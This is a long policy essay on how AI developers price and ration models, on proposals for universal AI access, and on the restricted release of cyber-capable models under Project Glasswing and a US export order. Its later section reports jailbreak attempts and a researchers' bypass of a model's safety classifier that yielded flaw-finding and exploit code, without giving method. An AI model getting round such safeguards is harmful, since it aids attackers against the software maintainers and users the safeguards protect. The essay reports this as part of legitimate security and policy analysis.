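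A developer that could tell the firm apart from individuals would not need to withhold the frontier version from anyone. It could charge the firm 200 and each individual 30 for that version. Total surplus would be 420, and the developer would keep all of it as profit. Better information about buyers would therefore widen access to the frontier version but leave buyers with no surplus.

### When computing capacity is scarce

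The objection to the menu assumes that the upgrade costs 3 and is worth 10. If capacity runs short and the price of computing power quadruples, the frontier version costs 20 to serve and the basic one 8, so the upgrade costs 12, more than the 10 it is worth. Giving everyone the frontier version would then produce a total surplus of 270, while the menu would produce 288. The menu would still earn the developer the most, and it would now also be the best of the three outcomes.

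Scarcity has the same effect when the developer cannot rent more computers at any price. Suppose the frontier version takes 5 units of capacity per customer, the basic version takes 2, and the developer has 23 units, just enough to serve the firm with frontier and nine individuals with basic. Upgrading one individual would take 3 more units, so the developer would have to drop one and a half basic users. That would lose 30 in value to gain 10. With only 5 units in total, even a public-spirited developer trying to maximize surplus would serve only the firm.

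The shadow price of a unit of capacity is the value it would have in its best alternative use. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) uses shadow prices to choose which model to offer a customer. A sale is worthwhile only if its expected revenue exceeds the total shadow price of the scarce resources it would use. When a resource is short, a highly capable model can fail this test if it tends to produce very long answers.

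Anthropic's accounts suggest that the shortage is real. In the third quarter of 2026, the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute and made an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because it included about $2 billion of charges for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit. The ratio of revenue to compute spending, which fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in a single quarter, is better evidence. Sacra notes that Anthropic attributed its lower margin mainly to the short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply.

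A developer profits from withholding its best version whether or not capacity is scarce, so its price list alone does not show why it does so. Its response to gaining capacity is better evidence. When Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent computers from SpaceX, it said the deal would let it raise usage limits for Claude Code and its API, so a shortage had caused at least some of its limits. If a developer had plenty of capacity and still kept its frontier model out of cheap plans, price discrimination would be the more likely explanation.

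Developers can also ration capacity by speed. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) study a seller that offers fast and slow hardware to buyers who know how urgent their tasks are. Using figures for two types of Nvidia chip, they calculate that offering two speeds earns 26 to 66 percent more profit than offering only the best single speed. Much of the gain comes from matching each task to suitable hardware. A slow service can therefore save real costs, whereas a seller may offer a weak model mainly to make the strong one look worth its price.

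### How a price list sorts many kinds of buyer

Real buyers come in more than two kinds. In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) work out the most profitable prices for a monopolist whose buyers each have many tasks. In their model, the seller does not know how much a buyer values each task and cannot see how the buyer divides tokens across tasks after the sale. Each additional token improves the result on a task by less than the one before.

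Under their assumptions, a single number, θ, sums up everything about a buyer that matters for pricing. In their worked example, a buyer has a share *s* of all possible tasks, each with value *w*, and θ = *w*√*s*. A law office with few high-value tasks (*w* = 0.8, *s* = 0.25) and a call center with many lower-value tasks (*w* = 0.4, *s* = 1) both have a θ of 0.4, so they choose the same plan and the seller doesn't need to tell them apart.

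The seller then offers larger plans at higher prices. As in the example of the firm and the individuals, it makes the smaller plans less generous than they should be, so that large buyers won't choose them. It increases the quality of each plan until the cost of a little more equals

θ − (1 − *F*(θ))/*f*(θ),

where *F*(θ) is the share of buyers below θ and *f*(θ) is the density of buyers at θ. Without the second term, the plan would be efficient. That term measures what the seller loses when a better small plan forces it to cut the price for everyone above. Where it exceeds θ, the seller offers nothing.

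In the worked example, *w* and *s* are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the seller turns away every buyer with a θ below one third. These are 56 percent of potential buyers, although they all value their first few tokens at more than the tokens cost. Bergemann and colleagues chose the distribution for convenience, so the percentage is not evidence about real markets. The menu for one firm and nine individuals happened to include everyone, but this example shows that a profitable menu need not do so.

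The pricing resembles a fixed fee plus usage charges because the seller wants to limit how much a buyer gets without distorting the mix of tokens the buyer uses. If the seller marked up output tokens more than input tokens, the buyer would write longer prompts to get shorter answers, and both sides would lose. The seller therefore prices every kind of token at the same multiple of its cost and collects the rest of its profit as a fee.

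| Buyer | Fee | Token prices | Cost of tokens used | Total paid | Paid per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 0.08 | 2 × cost | 0.06 | 0.21 | 3.33 |
| θ = 1 | 0.71 | 1 × cost | 5.88 | 6.58 | 1.12 |

The largest buyer pays the most above cost in total (0.71, against 0.15 for the smaller one) but pays much less per token. The paper's abstract refers to higher markups for more intensive users, but the paper's formulas give lower ones.

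The March 2026 revision, retitled *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, replaces the fee and the usage charge with a single payment for a budget, which the buyer spends on tokens priced at cost. The smaller buyer in the table would pay 0.21 for a budget of 0.06. In much the same way, a monthly ChatGPT or Claude subscription buys an allowance that stronger models use up faster. Smolin points out the similarity in *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview with the Toulouse School of Economics.

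API prices fit the theory less well. Developers charge every API customer the same price per token, with no separate fee. Smolin observes that a price equal to marginal cost would maximize total value, and suggests that sellers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. But a uniform price could equally be well above cost. Willison records that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 at twice the API price of GPT-5.4, an increase that is hard to explain as putting growth ahead of profit.

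Businesses also pay more per token than individuals do, although the theory predicts discounts for the heaviest users. Anthropic now charges enterprises $20 per seat plus the API price of everything they use, and OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026. Individuals can still get a large discount. Willison pays each company $100 a month, and calculated that 30 days of use would have cost him $2,180 at API prices, about 11 times the $200 he paid. Most subscribers surely use less and get a smaller discount.

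The likely explanation is that developers can tell businesses and individuals apart better than the theory assumes. A large company needs central administration, security controls and guarantees about its data, which it can't easily get by buying a thousand personal plans. This moves the market closer to the case in which the developer recognizes the firm, and it helps explain why a $100 plan includes a frontier model.

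Competition from open-weight models also changes the menu. In slides for a later talk, Bergemann and colleagues assume that anyone can buy these models at cost. Buyers with low values use only the open-weight models. Buyers in the middle get more from the leading developer than before, because it has to improve its offer to keep them. Buyers with high values get the same quality but pay less, since otherwise they would switch to the improved middle plan. The poorest buyers may therefore get their basic version from a rival, with no contribution from the leader's business customers.

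### What pays for free versions

In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of whom paid for a consumer subscription. Of the other 850 million or so, a few may have had access through an employer. If each of these 850 million sent 300 messages a month, with 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output per message, their use would come to 7.5 cents per user per month at the launch price of GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, or about $765 million a year in total. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price it would be $6 per user per month, or $61 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion. Actual costs for text are probably below these prices, but images and voice would add to them. The price gap is large enough that a free basic model looks easy to sustain, unlike a free frontier model.

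Investors helped pay for OpenAI's free users in 2026, although business customers are often said to pay for them. The company's operating loss widened to about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, GameBusiness.jp reports, so it spent roughly $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic is closer to covering its costs, with $6.6 billion of cash from operations in the first nine months of the year, but its free plan has tighter limits.

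A very profitable business division would let a company afford a free version, but one that wants to maximize profit has no reason to serve people at a loss unless it gets something in return. A lasting cross-subsidy therefore also needs a motive, such as a charitable mission, government pressure or the hope of future sales.

Advertising is a more ordinary way to fund free access. If advertisers pay more than 7.5 cents a month per user, they cover the cost of text chat on a small model, and business customers need not contribute. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements, while Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of them. Advertising would be more durable than a subsidy, but it would favor the users advertisers want to reach, who tend to live in rich countries. It also gives the developer little reason to offer free users a frontier model, unless a better model holds their attention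 long enough to cover its cost.

Free use can also be a promotion. People who try ChatGPT for free may later subscribe or ask their employer to buy it, and a developer that expects this can treat the cost as marketing. Developers end such promotions when growth is no longer their priority. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), OpenAI reportedly told employees in December 2026 to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users, as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

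The discounts on individual plans look more like a promotion than the free plans. A subscriber who uses $1,000 worth of tokens for $100 is expensive to serve unless API prices are many times the cost of providing the tokens, and OpenAI already halved the usage included in its $200 plan in September. Advertising alone could pay for free chat on a small model. People who now do serious work with frontier models on a personal plan are the most exposed to a change of policy, because a developer under pressure to show a profit could move them to the prices that businesses already pay.

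## The case that unequal AI use will widen other inequalities

If developers moved individuals to business prices, the people who kept using the strongest models would mainly be those whose work pays for them. Some writers think such a gap is already opening and will spread from AI to law, business and government. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the gap, which he describes as one in access to intelligence itself.

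Kevin Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, fears a country where whoever spends most on AI gets the most justice, the best opportunities and the most say in government. Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, is concerned with both how many people use AI and how intensively they use it. He measures the loss by how much better the average American would live if advanced AI were everywhere. By that standard, a student's gain counts in full even if the student could pay only $20 for it.

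The argument has four premises. First, people who use more and better AI get more useful results. Second, richer people and firms can buy more of it. Third, success in contests such as lawsuits, hiring and trading depends on being better than the other side. Fourth, the winners can spend part of their gains on more AI. The first three premises are enough to produce a lasting advantage, but the advantage keeps growing only if the fourth is also true.

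### A landlord's lawyer and a tenant

Frazier starts by noting that landlords hire attorneys and tenants mostly do not, an inequality older than AI. He then imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas, and has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. Her landlord's attorney used AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer used it to deny a claim, and her largest competitor used it to cut costs and undercut her prices.

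How cheaper AI affects the eviction case depends on how the quality of each side's work affects the outcome. Suppose that, at current prices, a tenant who spends $1 on AI produces work with a quality of 1, and that every tenfold increase in use adds 1. A landlord who spends $1,000 then produces work with a quality of 4. Suppose also that the landlord wins 80 percent of such cases. The table shows what happens if AI gets cheaper and each side's spending stays the same.

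| Price of AI | Tenant's quality | Landlord's quality | Landlord's chance if it equals its share of total quality | Landlord's chance if it depends on the difference in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| One tenth | 2 | 5 | 71% | 80% |
| One hundredth | 3 | 6 | 67% | 80% |

Wheeler's warning about falling prices holds in the last column, where the landlord's lead of 3 never shrinks. It fails if quality has a ceiling. Few evictions are complicated enough to benefit from endless legal research, and once both sides have found every argument that could sway the judge, spending more helps neither. A cheap model that is good enough for the case would have the same effect as a price cut. But a tenant who simply owes the rent may lose with any model.

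Frazier accepts that AI could help the weaker side, citing a study by the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko in which law professors judged answers to complex legal questions and preferred the AI's answers to other professors' 75 percent of the time. But a tenant with good answers still has to gather documents, meet deadlines and speak in court. Frazier adds that people without lawyers are unsure whether and how they may use AI. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) distinguishes people who lack AI from people who do not know what it can do. A lower price would not help the second group much.

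Frazier contrasts these people with big law firms that build their own AI, such as Kirkland & Ellis. Mike Scarcella reported for Reuters that Kirkland will spend $500 million on an AI platform over three to four years, starting with $100 million in 2026. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, points out that the 2026 sum is only about 1 percent of the firm's revenue, while software and internet companies spend about 13 percent of theirs on research and development. LawFuel's *A&O Shearman’s $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026) reports that most of A&O Shearman's $1.1 billion AI budget is lawyers' time rather than cash.

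Kirkland is also unlikely to oppose Maria. Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026) describes the main tool announced so far as one for the firm's private funds practice, where the other side can usually afford expensive lawyers too. A landlord's attorney in Laredo is more likely to use a subscription that a tenant's lawyer could also buy.

Still, Kirkland's plan suggests how money could buy an advantage that cheap tokens would not remove. By Martin's account, the firm concluded that AI that every firm can license gives nobody an edge. It is therefore building its platform around the working methods of 250 of its lawyers, and its outside partners are not allowed to resell the result. Bloomberg Law reports that the firm can replace the underlying model without rebuilding the platform. A rival would struggle to copy the firm's accumulated knowledge,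 and a larger token budget would not supply it.

Some firms with large AI budgets represent individuals. Morgan & Morgan, the largest US plaintiffs' firm, has committed at least $1 billion to its own AI, according to LawFuel's *Morgan & Morgan Bets $1 Billion On Its Own AI* (2026). Plaintiffs' firms commonly take a share of what the client wins, so a client with no money can still benefit from the firm's AI. Such a firm might take Maria's insurance claim, but probably not her eviction case, which offers no payout to share.

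### What a stronger agent is worth

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that AI agents could divide people more than earlier technologies did. Someone who runs many agents is more like an employer with a workforce than a person with a better tool, and agents can bargain or bid directly against each other. More agents do not always help, because near-identical ones repeat each other's work and returns can fall sharply. Several weaker agents can outperform one stronger agent, particularly if they use different models and tools.

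In December 2025, Anthropic tested the effect of agent quality on 69 of its employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed the participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded with one another, with no human involvement until the deals were done. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know which model they had, and they exchanged real goods based on the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets.

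In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so these differences are about 13 and 12 percent. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

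People represented by the weaker model hardly noticed their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was balanced. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. Haggling over a bicycle takes few tokens, so most people could afford the stronger agent. But they may not pay for it if they cannot tell that the weaker one is getting them worse deals, and competition among AI providers would then do little to close the gap.

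The participants were volunteers from one AI company, and other markets may leave less room for haggling. In the simulated consumer purchases of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weak agents paid only about 2 percent more. A household that bought $30,000 of goods a year this way would pay about $600 extra. The gap can be much larger in artificial games. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), models bargained over how to divide a sum. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a payoff of 83.35 when it made the proposals to GPT-4.1 mini, far more than a balanced split would give it.

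Sharp and colleagues suggest that a good-enough tier may serve most everyday uses of agents, even if frontier models remain better. That is plausible for filling in a benefits form, where the standard is fixed. In a negotiation, the standard depends on how capable the other side's agent is, so a model that was good enough last year may no longer be.

### Whether AI helps weaker workers most

Several experiments suggest that AI narrows gaps in skill. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group took 40 percent less time, graders rated their work 18 percent higher, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant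 raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in speed and quality, while the best workers gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

These results are a serious objection to any claim that AI must favor people who are already ahead. They don't resolve Frazier's concern about unequal access, because the workers who had AI in each study differed in skill but all had the same tool. If anything, the results support his case for giving everyone some AI.

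Sharp and colleagues also doubt that the effect would persist if AI moved from assisting workers to agents that do the whole job. A user's skill might then matter less and the quality of the agent more. Anthropic's experiment offers a hint of this. Participants with the stronger model did better, whereas telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not improve results once the company accounted for higher initial asking prices.

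In open-ended work, AI may widen gaps in skill even when everyone has the same model. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based adviser over WhatsApp. It had no effect on average, because owners who were already doing well improved their results by more than 15 percent while those who were struggling did about 10 percent worse. Unlike a support worker, who gets a suggestion for the problem at hand, a business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow.

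A tool that makes beginners more productive doesn't help those whom firms no longer hire. Sharp and colleagues cite studies finding that hiring for junior roles has fallen in industries exposed to AI while senior employment has held steady or grown, though economy-wide studies have found little change.

### Whether the gains compound

Suppose a large firm spends $1 million a year on AI and Maria spends $1,000. Each earns a 40 percent return and puts half of it into more AI, so their spending grows by 20 percent a year. After ten years the firm spends about $6.2 million and Maria about $6,200. The gap in dollars has grown sixfold, but the firm still spends 1,000 times as much as Maria. If the firm earned 60 percent and Maria 40 percent, the firm would spend about 2,230 times as much as Maria after ten years. If the returns were reversed, it would spend about 450 times as much.

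For their lead to grow in relative terms, heavy users must therefore earn more on each extra dollar, the opposite of diminishing returns. Sharp and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A dominant firm could use its customers' data to improve its agents, as AI developers do with their models, and so attract more customers. Kirkland's platform might work similarly if every case improved it. But Kirkland is paying for the platform with revenue it earned mostly without AI, so the spending supports the claim that rich firms can buy more AI better than the claim that AI made them rich. Kirkland also did not tell Bloomberg Law what would make it reconsider the $500 million if such capabilities became common sooner than expected.

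Other companies besides Uber have spent more on AI without clear benefits. Asia Times' *Token inequality* (2026) reports that US business spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and early 2026, and that some technology firms rank engineers by how many tokens they use. One employee used 281 billion tokens in a month, which would cost $56,200 even if all of them were cache reads on Claude Fable 5.2. By July, ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) reported that firms which used AI for everything had seen costs rise without a similar rise in productivity. If that is typical, the largest users are well into diminishing returns, and the fourth premise is the weakest of the four.

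Maria might fall behind even if her first dollars would earn the highest return, because she may lack the cash or time to find that out. This is a reason to help small users start, whether or not large users pull further ahead every year.

### A guaranteed allowance

Frazier proposes a "Token Floor", a monthly allocation that every American could spend on any certified model. Congress would create an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases from certified providers. He suggests paying for the program with a charge on the revenue of large frontier developers, or with part of the money that telecommunications companies already contribute toward universal service.

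Giving 340 million Americans an allowance of $20 a month each would cost about $82 billion a year before any bulk discount. Each monthly allowance would pay for two of the agent tasks priced earlier if they were run on Claude Fable 5.2, or 111 if they were run on GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annual revenue of roughly $85 billion worldwide, so a 10 percent charge on that revenue would raise about $8.5 billion. That is $2 per American per month, enough for 11 tasks on Luna or one on Fable every four months. Limiting the $20 allowance to the poorest fifth of the population would cut its cost to about $16 billion a year.

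The other source of money is the Universal Service Fund. Inside Towers' *USF, AI Draw Big Debates by MMTC FCC Former Leadership Panel* quotes Mignon Clyburn, a former FCC commissioner, calling the fund's framework "not sustainable" because its contribution base is shrinking. A similar subsidy, the Affordable Connectivity Program, paid up to $30 a month toward internet service for about 23 million households until its money ran out in 2024. Sharp and colleagues warn that people with few alternatives are likely to depend on agents most, so if an AI allowance also ran out of money, its end would hurt the people it was meant to help.

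Even a small allowance is valuable in the eviction example because returns diminish, despite the common objection that an allowance raises the minimum without removing the lead of the rich. Another $20 raises the tenant's quality from 1 to 2.3. The landlord's chance of winning then falls from 80 to 63 percent if each side's chance equals its share of the total quality. It falls to 68 percent if the chance depends instead on the difference in quality, with each point multiplying the odds by the same factor. Under this second assumption, the landlord could restore its old odds only by spending $21,000 instead of $1,000. That would rarely be worthwhile for one apartment, although it might be for a large company defending a policy that affects thousands of customers.

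The supply of computing power is a harder problem. While capacity is short, an allowance would increase demand without adding computers, so some of the public money would raise prices or lengthen queues. Funding new capacity might then do more good than funding the allowance.

### Public computers and subsidized subscriptions

A public computing program gives researchers and others time on computers that the government owns, rents or receives as donations. A US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource in 2023, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024. Anthropic spent more than three times that estimate on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A public program of the proposed size can support research but cannot train a frontier model or serve the whole population. Without a developer's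 agreement, it can run only open-weight models.

Such a program may suit public-interest organizations better than it suits Maria. At a panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, Frazier said that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated an AI incident without pay, using $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI itself had supplied. An independent source of computing power would have made them less reliant on the company, but it would not have given them the files they lacked.

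Governments could instead buy subscriptions for their citizens. The *Guardian* reported in August 2025 that Britain's technology secretary and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed ChatGPT Plus for the whole country, at a cost of up to £2 billion, although the minister never took the idea very seriously. That would have been about £29 per resident, far below the usual price of a year's subscription. Estonia chose a narrower program, which began in September 2025 by giving AI tools to about 20,000 secondary-school students. A school program can teach people to use AI as well as pay for it, which matters if a lack of know-how is part of the problem.

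A national subscription is simpler than an allowance but ties the public to one supplier. Frazier makes this objection to Altman's "Universal Basic Compute", under which every citizen would get a share of an OpenAI model's capacity. He fears that a single private company would have too much control, and wants people to choose their model the way they choose their bank. An ordinary subscription may also be too small for contests that reward heavy use. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes himself as middle-class and says he keeps running out of tokens.

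### Duties to serve on fair terms

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose barring AI developers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality, cutting off customers for competing with them, or using customers' data to copy their products. Their main example is Windsurf, a coding startup that relied on Claude. Anthropic cut off the startup's access in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy it, and an Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company joining a rival.

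Such rules need little public spending, but someone has to investigate complaints and decide which differences in treatment are unjust. US law imposed similar duties on railroads and later on telegraph and telephone companies. The European Union already restricts how large digital platforms treat businesses that depend on them. But Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend those rules to generative AI services, and they want Congress and the states to act instead.

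A duty on Anthropic to sell tokens to every customer at the same price would protect a software firm like Windsurf more than Maria, who still could not afford many tokens at that price. She would benefit indirectly if the duty made competing applications better or cheaper.

A broader rule against charging different customers different prices could even hurt her. Suppose the earlier example of a firm and individuals had only six individuals, and the developer had to sell one version at one price. It would earn 175 by selling to everyone but 195 by selling to the firm alone, so the individuals would lose even the basic version. Ramzanali and Wheeler's proposal avoids this to the extent that regulators treat a menu open to all customers as fair.

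For markets where agents bargain with each other, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another option, credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar capability. This might work on a site for used goods, where a buyer can turn to another seller, but a tenant in a dispute with a landlord cannot switch to an opponent whose attorney uses a weaker model.

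Any duty to serve would also need an exception for customers who might use a model to cause serious harm. Developers would then have to judge who is dangerous, and could use the exception to turn away a competitor.

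## The case for limiting the strongest models to approved users

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding software flaws to put on general sale. It gave the model to organizations it had chosen, and for nine weeks nobody else could buy it or an equivalent from Anthropic.

The reason to limit access is that attackers can exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Software contains errors, called vulnerabilities, that an intruder can use to steal data or take over a computer. A model that finds them helps both the software's maintainers and its attackers. But an attacker can use a flaw the day it is found, while a maintainer has to confirm it, write a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this slower work as the new bottleneck in cybersecurity. If everyone gets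 the model on the same day, attackers are ahead until the patches are in place. Giving it to maintainers first lets them fix some of the flaws before attackers start looking.

### What a head start can achieve

Suppose the maintainers with access fix 10 percent of the remaining serious flaws in their software every week. After nine weeks, 39 percent are left, and after 26 weeks, 6 percent. But if they maintain only half of the software that matters, 69 percent of all serious flaws are left after nine weeks and 53 percent after 26. The developer would therefore reduce flaws more by doubling the share of software covered than by waiting nearly three times as long.

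Every additional organization also brings a risk that an employee misuses the model or that someone steals a password. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of such a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one among *n* organizations is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 5 percent for 50 organizations, 18 percent for 200 and 63 percent for 1,000. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. With that many users, a failure is practically certain, so a developer that wants to reach them all must find a way to sell the model without its most dangerous abilities.

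The head start ends when attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have one within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release it without safeguards. OpenAI came close sooner. Within 80 days of Mythos Preview's appearance, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 26, 2026) described OpenAI's Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting vulnerabilities. Sol was weaker at attack than that result suggests, because in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox it found flaws but did not build a complete working exploit on its own.

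### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its program for approved users, on April 7. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model was expensive, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organizations. Price was therefore not much of an obstacle for approved organizations, and others could not get access by paying more.

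By the beginning of June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, though this figure does not show how many they had fixed. Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. It chose them mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

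On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model at the same price. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic explained that the versions differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that detect certain requests. When a Fable user asks about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or appears to be copying the model through distillation, a classifier can pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity restrictions. Unlike in ordinary versioning, where buyers choose which version to buy, Anthropic decided who could use Mythos 5.

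The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. If the figure were exactly 5 percent and one session in 10,000 were malicious, at least 499 of every 500 flagged sessions would be innocent. Most people never ask about the restricted subjects, so these false alarms fall mainly on those who do. Anthropic decided that Fable would hand off most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would lose much of what they had paid for. Approving known security teams and scientists spares the users whom the classifiers hurt most.

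Outsiders can't easily judge when safeguards are good enough for a general release. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. One week later it said its own safeguards were robust enough. The company had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, and an outside bug-hunting program had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

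### The export order

Meanwhile, the US government was working on a voluntary system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on June 2, directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The government would also help choose those partners. This part of the order explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

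Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing powers over exports to go much further. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received a letter on June 12 ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips.

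The letter cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* gives the stated concern as a risk that the models could reach military or intelligence users in hostile countries. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

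Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. When the company repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, removing Fable denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and supplied most of the public evidence about the bypass. Still, the government let the model return after the company trained a better classifier, which is consistent with Anthropic's account. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more routine programming.

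On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," according to a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes via Bloomberg. These were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable on June 30, and Fable went back on sale worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

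### Who kept access and who lost it

The order covered only the two new models. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale, and some early partners, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Otherwise the order cut off both Americans and foreigners, but they did not all regain access at the same time.

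| Users | What they lost on June 12 | When they got it |
|---|---|---|
| General public in all countries | Fable 5 | July 1 |
| Selected US organizations | Mythos 5 | From June 26 |
| Other Glasswing partners, US and foreign | Mythos 5 | Anthropic was still discussing this with the government on June 30 |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Probably a promised place, not working access | By September 10 |

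Reports conflict on when ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists it, along with NATO, among the organizations that Anthropic had to cut off. But on June 1 Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) said ENISA was still waiting for access, and in September Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was only then providing the access it had promised three months earlier. By then a newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed, but ENISA could not use it.

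Britain fared no better at first. The prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance," according to The Next Web.

### OpenAI's list and the position in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on the day the government restored access to Mythos 5 for selected US organizations. At the government's request, Sol was also limited at first to approved organizations. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the first group at around 20. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback on them. The limit also applied to Terra and Luna, the cheaper models in the series. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default," because it kept the best tools from security teams as well as everyone else. Quartz (2026) reports that the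 general release began on July 9, 13 days after the limited release, once the administration had approved it.

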